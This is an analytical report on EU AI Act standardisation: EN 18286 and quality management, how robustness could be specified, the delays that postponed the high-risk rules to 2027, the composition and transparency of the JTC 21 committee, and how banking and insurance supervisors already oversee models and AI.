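EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* names no other article. The article requires a provider to have, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, a system for managing data, a plan for monitoring products after sale, and a way to report serious incidents. The clauses of the standard's October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follow this list closely.

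Under the draft, however, the provider must choose a method of compliance for each requirement in Articles 9 to 15: a cited harmonised standard, specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard, or a technical solution of its own. Following EN 18286, even perfectly, gives a company no presumption that its system is accurate, robust or under proper human control. Technical documentation (Article 11) is a partial exception, because the Commission requested no separate standard for it and wanted the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, to cover it.

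Even for Article 17, the legal effect is less clear than the citation suggests. The Commission's request describes the presumption in Article 40 of the Act as covering conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. An authority will probably still treat compliance with EN 18286 as good evidence of a proper quality system, but whether the burden of proof formally shifts depends on the current wording of Article 40.

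### Whose risk a company manages

The European Commission asked for a new standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, although the European standards bodies generally prefer international standards. Its request allows a harmonised standard to be based on an international one only if the two are compatible in purpose and approach. In the Commission's view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the quality management system that the Act requires.

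| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop, sell or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| What counts as success | Meeting the standard and the organisation's own AI objectives | Meeting the legal requirements, at least those of the AI Act |
| What "risk" means | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability and severity of harm |
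| Where outsiders come in | A separate impact assessment | The definition of harm, which includes interference with fundamental rights |
| What a company may leave out | Any of 38 controls, with reasons | No legal requirement that applies to it |

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover internal risks and risks to people outside the organisation. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 concerns people outside the organisation, and EN 18286 has a clause on risks to the working of the management system itself. The common summary that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation and EN 18286 manages risks to people outside it is therefore too simple.

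The two standards differ more in how they weigh harm to outsiders. Company B in the proctoring example let its software fail to detect up to 10% of the students in any one skin-tone group. Under ISO/IEC 42001, B has to consider those students, but it can weigh the effect on them against its own objectives, such as getting the product to market this year. Under the draft of EN 18286, the cost to B of retraining its software is not part of the risk. Severity depends on how many people the system harms, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the victims are under 18, so B's risk rating should go up if it sells to schools.

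B would also find it harder to defend its 10% limit by pointing to its own policy. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. According to a note, this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which includes customer expectations. If the law forbids the gap between groups, B's system has poor quality under the draft's definition, even if every university that bought it is satisfied.

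But EN 18286 does not set a maximum failure rate either. It defines risk control as keeping risks within "specified levels", which have to be set elsewhere. An outside auditor may never review B's choice, because the Act lets providers of education software assess their own conformity. A company subject to this binding law may not hear from an authority until something has gone wrong, whereas a company that holds a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has at least been audited by an outside body.

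In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, set out what it expected of the new standards. Tamponi and colleagues report that it wanted cross-sector requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for a provider to choose suitable tests. A list of optional controls is unlikely to meet that expectation, which is an argument against ISO/IEC 42001 separate from the question of whose risk it manages. EN 18286 does not meet it on its own either, so whether the new standards do will depend mainly on those covering risk, accuracy and robustness.

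### Robustness, a word that resists specification

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The Commission's request has only two sentences on robustness. One asks for specifications, and the other says they must cover everything in the relevant paragraph of Article 15. The law leaves the detail to the standard, but the request refers the standard's writers back to the law. The request is more helpful on accuracy, where it says standards must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics.

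Tamponi and colleagues find no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds in the Act's provisions on robustness. This gap is acknowledged in the Act, which requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement. Robustness generally means that a system performs about as well as usual when its input changes a little. Applying this definition requires specifying what the paper calls "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must remain stable, and "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand.

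The answer to the first question depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept more false alarms from its detector. Either system could keep the same overall accuracy under new conditions and still make more of the errors that matter to its users.

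The paper illustrates the second question with two studies of AI that detects disease in medical images. In the first, researchers trained a model to find kidney cancer in tissue slides, then attacked it with images altered to mislead it, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the second, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. The first study measured resistance to attack and the second measured whether the model still worked on a different population, so a model could do well in one test and badly in the other.

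These two studies were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often tests differ this much. Their shared method also weakens the case against general standards. Both teams measured how well the model separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change, using the same statistic. A general standard could therefore require a before-and-after comparison for every system, and a standard for each sector could specify which changes to test.

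A testable requirement for the tuberculosis model might read as follows, with invented numbers. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 X-rays from each of three hospitals that supplied no training data. At each hospital, the model must detect at least 85% of confirmed cases, with no more than 10% false alarms. The provider repeats the test after every update and keeps the images so an authority can check the result. A requirement of this kind needs a metric, a set of conditions, suitable data, a limit and a rule for combining results.

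Whether a model passes can depend solely on how its results are combined. Suppose each hospital has the same number of confirmed cases, and the model detects 94%, 93% and 74% of them. The average is 87%, so the model passes if the requirement applies to the average and fails if it applies to each hospital. A standard that only requires providers to "test for robustness in relevant conditions" lets them choose the average, so the model can pass even though it misses 26% of cases at the third hospital.

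Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers: general standards for shared terms and principles, sector standards for specific risks, and a repository of recommended tests that the standards bodies would update as methods improve. Providers could propose new methods for the repository. A repository would suit a fast-moving field better than a document that takes years to revise, but someone would have to maintain it and reject tests that are too easy. Tamponi and colleagues say that an existing OECD catalogue of such tools is out of date.

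The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. The authors doubt that such standards can also be specific enough, and they are probably right about robustness. A general standard can require a provider to justify its chosen robustness limit, but it can hardly set the same limit for X-ray software and exam software.

### Can a product standard protect fundamental rights?

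EU product standards were first developed for physical hazards. If a lift cable snaps, the harm is clear, and engineers can calculate the load the cable must bear. It is harder to say in advance when software violates a right. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit many rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The same face-recognition software, with the same error rate, could be lawful at a passport gate and unlawful at a political demonstration, and its maker may not know everywhere customers will use it.

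The usual formula for risk also works badly for rights. It combines probability with severity, so a rare harm can look like a small risk. If software wrongly stops the benefits of one claimant in 10,000, then in a country with two million claimants, 200 people lose their income. An engineer might consider that error rate excellent, but a court would still ask whether each of the 200 had a fair chance to object.

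The draft of EN 18286 partly addresses this. It says that severity need not be a number, and it suggests ways to check whether measures to protect rights work: testing in real conditions and consulting affected people or their representatives, independent experts, and the public bodies that enforce those rights. However, these suggestions are in a note and the annex on consultation is informative, so neither is binding. A provider could conform to the standard without speaking to anyone affected, unless another clause or the Act required it to.

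There is still a good case that risk management combined with reproducible tests can protect rights. Many violations begin with a measurable fault, such as software failing to detect darker faces. The provider, a university and an authority can all run a test specified in the standard and should get about the same figure. Risk management requires the provider to look for such faults, reduce them and keep monitoring the system after the sale. Makers of medical devices have long worked this way, although deciding which side effects are acceptable is also a value judgement. The Commission's request supports this approach by asking for test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

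The case for using standards to protect rights is strongest for discrimination and for rights that depend on records and explanations. A standard can require error rates by group, or a log that lets a claimant reconstruct a decision. The case is much weaker for freedom of expression or human dignity, because no test set can show whether people have stopped attending protests for fear of cameras. A standard would be most useful if it produced the evidence a court needs and left the court to decide whether a right has been violated. The presumption of conformity undermines this division, because it gives a provider that passes the tests an advantage on the legal question as well.

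### How late standards changed the law

The rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had wanted all the standards by 31 August 2025, a deadline it set ten weeks in advance. By the summer of 2026 CEN and CENELEC had adopted only EN 18286, and the Commission had not yet cited it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, according to a document in the records of the Austrian Parliament. The text that went to the Council of the European Union (2026) before adoption lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons for changing the Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, is dated 8 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered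 into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.

The new law fixes 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules, 16 months later than planned, and August 2028 for the rules on AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same for the Annex III uses.

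Harmonised standards are voluntary, so in principle the rules could have started without them. The draft of EN 18286 explains that legislators write such requirements so that compliance can be assessed without a harmonised standard. But a small company would have had to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" robustness means, and might have had to start again once the standard appeared. National authorities could also have reached different answers. These problems are real, but the delay also leaves people unprotected. A job applicant who faces a biased hiring tool in early 2027 will not have the protection originally promised for August 2026, because legislators postponed the rules when a voluntary standard was not ready.

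The request covers ten areas, and only quality management has a cited standard. The table shows the status of the other nine in the second half of 2026. "prEN" marks a draft standard.

| Requested area | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent out for enquiry, draft of May 2026 |
| Data sets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Working drafts in January 2026 |
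| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, Slovenian edition of July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | In prEN 18229-1 in January 2026 | Present place unclear |
| Accuracy | Part 4 of the EN 18229 series | Project began in August 2026 |
| Robustness | In prEN 18229-2 in January 2026 | Present place unclear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, Slovenian edition of July 2026 |
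| Conformity assessment | None among the drafts of January 2026 | Unclear |

The stages come from the list of January 2026 working documents in Nannini and colleagues and from three published drafts: CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The committee has rearranged the trustworthiness series since January, when the first part covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The title of that part now mentions only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, still has "accuracy and robustness" in the title of the second part but describes the content as transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-backed project that supports standards experts, calls the same part "Transparency". Accuracy has its own DIN project, which began on 4 August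 2026.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published practical recommendations on robustness. In them, it describes the second part of the series as the future basis for assessing robustness, which may no longer be correct. The recommendations give companies in Spain some guidance, but following them brings no presumption of conformity.

Some standards could miss the new dates as well. EN 18286 took about a year from its enquiry draft to its citation. At that speed, a draft that goes out for enquiry in January 2027 would be cited in January 2028, a month after the rules for Annex III start to apply. CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts, which may save some months. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it before the work on accuracy is finished.

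## Committee records: who writes the European standards

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, wrote EN 18286 and is writing the standards that are still missing. Its members choose the wording of standards that can later give a provider a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members or the minutes of their meetings. Much of what outsiders know comes from a campaign group's count, some interviews and the papers of an official inquiry.

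### How the committee works

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. An expert who wants to help write a standard joins one of these bodies, pays its fee and asks for a place in the national delegation. The committee has five working groups:

- Working Group 1 advises on strategy and hosts a task group on inclusiveness.
- Working Group 2 writes the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.
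- Working Group 3 deals with engineering, including data sets and bias.
- Working Group 4 deals with foundations and social effects, and writes the trustworthiness series.
- Working Group 5 deals with cybersecurity.

Once a working group agrees on a draft, CEN and CENELEC send it out for public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. The working group deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it. Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

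The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials attend as observers without a vote. Five of them work in the unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist whose requirements include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, their scope and how the drafts fit together. Commission officials may have more influence than some voting members, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard.

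EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent groups with less money than industry. The grants in the table are yearly averages and cover all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
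| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counts the committee's members. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the committee's secretariat for a list and received no answer. Its researchers then searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, where many experts advertise their work on the committee and tag one another, and found 143 people who said they were involved.

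| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

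The method misses anyone who does not mention the committee online, and a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention it than a civil servant does. The register had more than 200 experts at the time, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), so the count missed more than a quarter of them. But the Commission agreed that industry was in the majority. It called this "a functional feature of standards", which are highly technical and need industry's input.

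A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee. It based this on a questionnaire that the task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or who counted as independent.

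The two figures may not conflict. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants in its data as independents, the split would be 38% company staff and 62% others. Whether companies hold a majority therefore depends on whom the consultants represent, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly.

### From presence to influence

A headcount shows who could have shaped a standard but not whose wording ended up in the text, because it counts an expert who attends twice a year the same as the person who edits the draft. For example, SBS counts as one organisation among many, but it leads the group that wrote EN 18286.

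Interviews give more direct evidence of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards, who described several ways large companies get more than one voice. A company with branches in several countries can join the standards body in each. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and make much the same point, and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the terms on which everyone else contributes.

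These accounts explain how companies could influence the standards, but a campaign group chose the interviewees, and none of the examples links a specific clause to a company. The most useful witness is probably Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time and had less reason to criticise it. He said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

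Quality management is a partial test of this. If the global companies had controlled the outcome, Europe would probably have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 with few changes. Instead, the Commission rejected it and the working group wrote EN 18286. The companies did not get what Hallensleben says they want here, but that seems to be because the Commission can refuse a text, not because of the committee's balance. They may still have shaped individual clauses.

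A researcher measuring influence over clauses would have to compare each participant's written proposals with successive drafts to see which wording survived. CEN and CENELEC's rules make this hard, because working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and experts may not reveal who said what without consent. Researchers can join the drafting themselves, though. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, call on academics to take part much more and tell colleagues at Lund University that any employee can get involved. Researchers who joined would see the drafts but would need permission to publish a comparison.

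Better balance would not solve every problem. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. More lawyers and campaigners on the committee would help with the expertise. On legitimacy, *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see, in which standards bodies either decide by themselves questions such as how much bias is acceptable, arguably without a mandate, or seek consensus among groups whose interests differ too much to reach one. A committee can easily avoid this dilemma by requiring a procedure and leaving the acceptable result open. Hallensleben himself called the usual focus on process unsatisfactory, because it makes outcomes harder to enforce.

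### Skipping the formal vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to speed up the work. They can now publish a standard without a formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry is positive. They also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of experts who were already active finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

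The change matters most for people outside the working groups, who may first see a draft at the enquiry. Suppose an organisation for blind people comments that the draft on human oversight does not require the stop button to work with a screen reader. Under the normal procedure, the working group deals with the comment before the formal vote. Under the shortened one, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard unchanged and take up the comment in the next version. If the Commission cites the standard in the meantime, a provider can follow it and receive the presumption of conformity even if its stop button does not work with a screen reader.

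Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, according to ETUC, and the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take them into account. The *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the decision as exceptional and temporary. CEN and CENELEC say that they consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that they aimed to have the standards by the end of 2026.

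A national body that agrees with the blind people's organisation can still vote against the draft at the enquiry, and may be more willing to do so when there is no later vote. The Commission can also decline to cite the standard. But a national body may hesitate to block a whole standard over one missing sentence, especially when the standard is already late. EN 18286 still had its formal vote, so the effect of skipping that vote will only be visible in later standards.

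### Two court rulings and a complaint

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated them as part of EU law even though private bodies write them. It relied partly on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the work and a check of the final drafts. *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) opened harmonised standards to the public on the principle that people should have free access to the law.

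Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to take this further. If a standard is part of the law, it argued, the public should also know who wrote it. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked the Commission to make four changes:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- have consultants name the clients they represent
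- publish minutes and working documents
- bring more balance to the committee.

Anjinho opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK in September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. One concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it "is not responsible for the content" of the standards bodies' work. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found this statement hard to reconcile with the case law.

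In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result, but maintained that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies. It read the 2024 ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, and that minutes never become law. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

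The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI and know most about it. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against publishing them. A register could list an expert's employer, such as Microsoft, without excluding the expert. At present the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the officials who monitor the work cannot look up an expert's employer there.

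In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but that transparency remained an issue. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

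Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press for more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision on 27 November under the heading *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

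The decision clears the Commission's supervision, but it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. The Court has not yet ruled on whether the public may see the committee minutes for a standard that is already part of EU law. The citation of EN 18286 makes a test case possible.

### The proposal for a new regulation

The rules for European standards bodies date from 2012. An official evaluation in June 2025 highlighted how slowly they work, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation aimed at cutting the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and organisations other than the recognised standards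 bodies could contribute.

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusiveness requirements and better access to standards among the main changes. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, expects open-source developers to benefit significantly. For the dispute over JTC 21, it matters most whether the final law makes standards bodies publish affiliations and minutes, because a general duty to be transparent would leave CEN and CENELEC free to argue that a newsletter and a website are enough.

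SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. SMEunited, one of those groups, had already warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when standards are not ready. The AI Act already allows them. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would make it much clearer who is responsible for the text, and the Commission's own documents fall under the EU's law on public access. But the Commission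 would lose some of the technical knowledge that companies bring to a committee. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) also warns in *Common Specifications* that copyright questions remain unresolved and that adopting such specifications before the wider reform could cause fragmentation.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the new regulation. JTC 21 will probably write most of the missing AI standards under the old rules.

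## Rulebooks and supervisory surveys: finance, insurance and medicine

While JTC 21 writes new standards for the EU AI Act, the supervisors of banks, insurers and medical devices already have binding rules, many older than the OECD principles. Most have explained how their existing rules apply to AI instead of writing new ones. This section discusses insurers' use of AI on their customers, not the insurance they sell against losses from AI.

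| | Banking (US) | Insurance | Medical devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest AI principles | Robustness, accountability | Fairness, transparency | Safety, robustness |
| Main duty | Manage the risk of faulty models | Treat customers fairly | Show that a device is safe and effective |
| Supervisor's power | Orders and fines for unsafe practices or breaches of law | Examinations, fines, loss of licence | Refusal of authorisation, recalls |
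| Public evidence of practice | Very little | Surveys of insurers | Summaries of authorised devices |

### Banking: validation and independent challenge

American bank supervisors dealt with faulty models long before they dealt with AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It covered any method that uses statistics or economics to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition included credit-scoring models built with machine learning, so the supervisors did not need a separate rule for them.

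SR 11-7 asked banks to validate their models, which means checking that they work as intended. Validation has three parts:

1. Conceptual soundness. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
2. Ongoing monitoring. They check whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model unreliable, and how often staff override it.
3. Outcomes analysis. They compare predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank has to find out why and may have to rebuild it.

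Banks also needed "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. The supervisors said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst whom managers can ignore has no influence. People who built or used a model were generally not to validate it. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and to stop using or tightly restrict any model with significant deficiencies.

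Outcomes analysis makes validation more demanding than an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, because the validator compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes as well as checking the model against the bank's own procedures. But the protected party changes, because validation mainly addresses risk to the bank. A model that predicts defaults accurately can pass even if it rejects creditworthy people from one neighbourhood, since the bank may lose little by turning them away.

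On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
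| Model risk | Adverse consequences, such as financial loss, poor decisions or damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Status | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | Banks face no supervisory criticism for not following it |

Validation and effective challenge remain as "sound practice". This change of status matters most because it removes much of the pressure that examinations put on banks. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a uniform definition of "unsafe or unsound" in a rule meant to focus examiners on material financial risks, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026). A model that wrongly refuses a few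 hundred borrowers will rarely threaten a bank's finances, so those borrowers must rely on fair lending law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and its appendix on compliance.

One reason for a lighter approach is that a small bank with a few simple models may gain little from validating them every year. Another is that when examiners enforce guidance like a rule, regulators bypass the public procedure for making rules. Large banks will probably keep most of their validation teams, because bad models cost money and because, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes, banks and their suppliers have relied heavily on the old guidance. Excluding generative AI is harder to defend, since new kinds of systems usually warrant closer checks.

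The OCC (2026) partly filled that gap on 4 November with a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Its sixteen components include testing, human oversight and suppliers. Examiners can consider what happens if a system fails and how much it may do on its own. By those measures, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the components mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

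By June 2026, examiners had nevertheless begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools. Their power to insist on changes is less certain. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants supervisors to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

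Bank examination findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many models validators have stopped or how often examiners have found a validation inadequate. As a result, banking has less public evidence that testing is done than any other sector, even though its account of testing is the most detailed.

### Insurance: old duties of fair treatment

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) began with non-binding principles for AI in insurance. In 2021 its expert group on digital ethics proposed six: proportionality, fairness, transparency and explainability, human oversight, data governance, and robustness.

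EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) links similar ideas to existing law and addresses national supervisors, who can enforce that law. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) explains that the opinion interprets EU laws on insurers' governance, the sale of insurance, digital resilience and data protection, without adding new rules. Among insurance uses of AI, the AI Act classes only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, so the opinion matters most for car and home insurance.

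Proportionality determines how much an insurer has to do. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) supports judging proportionality by the effect on customers as well as by the insurer's size and complexity. Otherwise, a small insurer that uses a crude model to reject claims could face few checks because of its size.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, took the same approach worldwide. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system and applies existing insurance principles to such systems without setting new standards. The paper is more specific than the OECD about harm. Insurers can use AI to work out which loyal customers will tolerate a higher price and charge them more for the same risk, or to price risks so finely that some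 people can no longer afford cover. To judge how risky a system is, a supervisor can ask whether customers can find out how it reached a decision and get the decision reversed.

In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The OECD principles heavily influenced the bulletin, according to Kennedys' *Understanding the NAIC model AI bulletin*. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024) explains that the bulletin's legal force comes from older state laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination, which apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

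Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written AI programme covering governance, consumer notice, risk controls, suppliers and responses to regulators' questions, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is here, but who will regulate it?* notes that regulators only encourage testing for errors and bias. An insurer could therefore meet the main expectation with documents and never measure whether it treats one group worse than another. This replaces a principle with a procedure, although the ban on unfair discrimination still applies to the result.

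By March 2025, 24 states had adopted the bulletin with few or no changes. Two months later, Holland & Knight (2025) saw no sign of significant enforcement. Regulators then disagreed over whether to write a binding model law (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). They did agree to a 2026 pilot of questionnaires and checklists for examining insurers' AI, despite heavy criticism from trade groups (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

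### What insurers told the commissioners

The commissioners have also surveyed companies in four lines of insurance and counted how many used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it.

| Line of insurance | Companies that answered | Using, planning or exploring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 93 | 92% |

The percentages are not fully comparable because the life and health surveys counted generalised linear models as AI, while the car and home surveys told insurers to leave them out. Insurers have used these standard statistical methods for decades, and a health insurer could count as an AI user on the basis of them alone.

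The health survey is the most useful one here because it asked about testing. Sixteen states sent the survey under their powers to examine insurers, mainly to companies with over $250 million in yearly premiums. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reported the results for the commissioners. About 84 companies answered most of the questions on testing.

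| Practice | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Test the data for bias | 59 | 25 |
| Test outcomes for bias | 63 | 21 |
| Infer protected characteristics, such as race | 32 | 52 |
| Audit AI models | 59 | 25 |
| Document the accuracy of outcomes | 69 | 15 |
| Document unfair discrimination | 53 | 31 |

Three quarters of the companies tested outcomes for bias, more than one would expect from the bulletin's mild wording. But an insurer cannot compare how it treats Black and white customers without knowing or estimating each customer's race. The most common way to estimate race uses a person's first name, surname and address. At least 31 of the 63 companies that tested outcomes did not infer any protected characteristics. Some may have had records of race from medical or administrative files, and others may have tested only for differences by age or sex, which insurers usually know.

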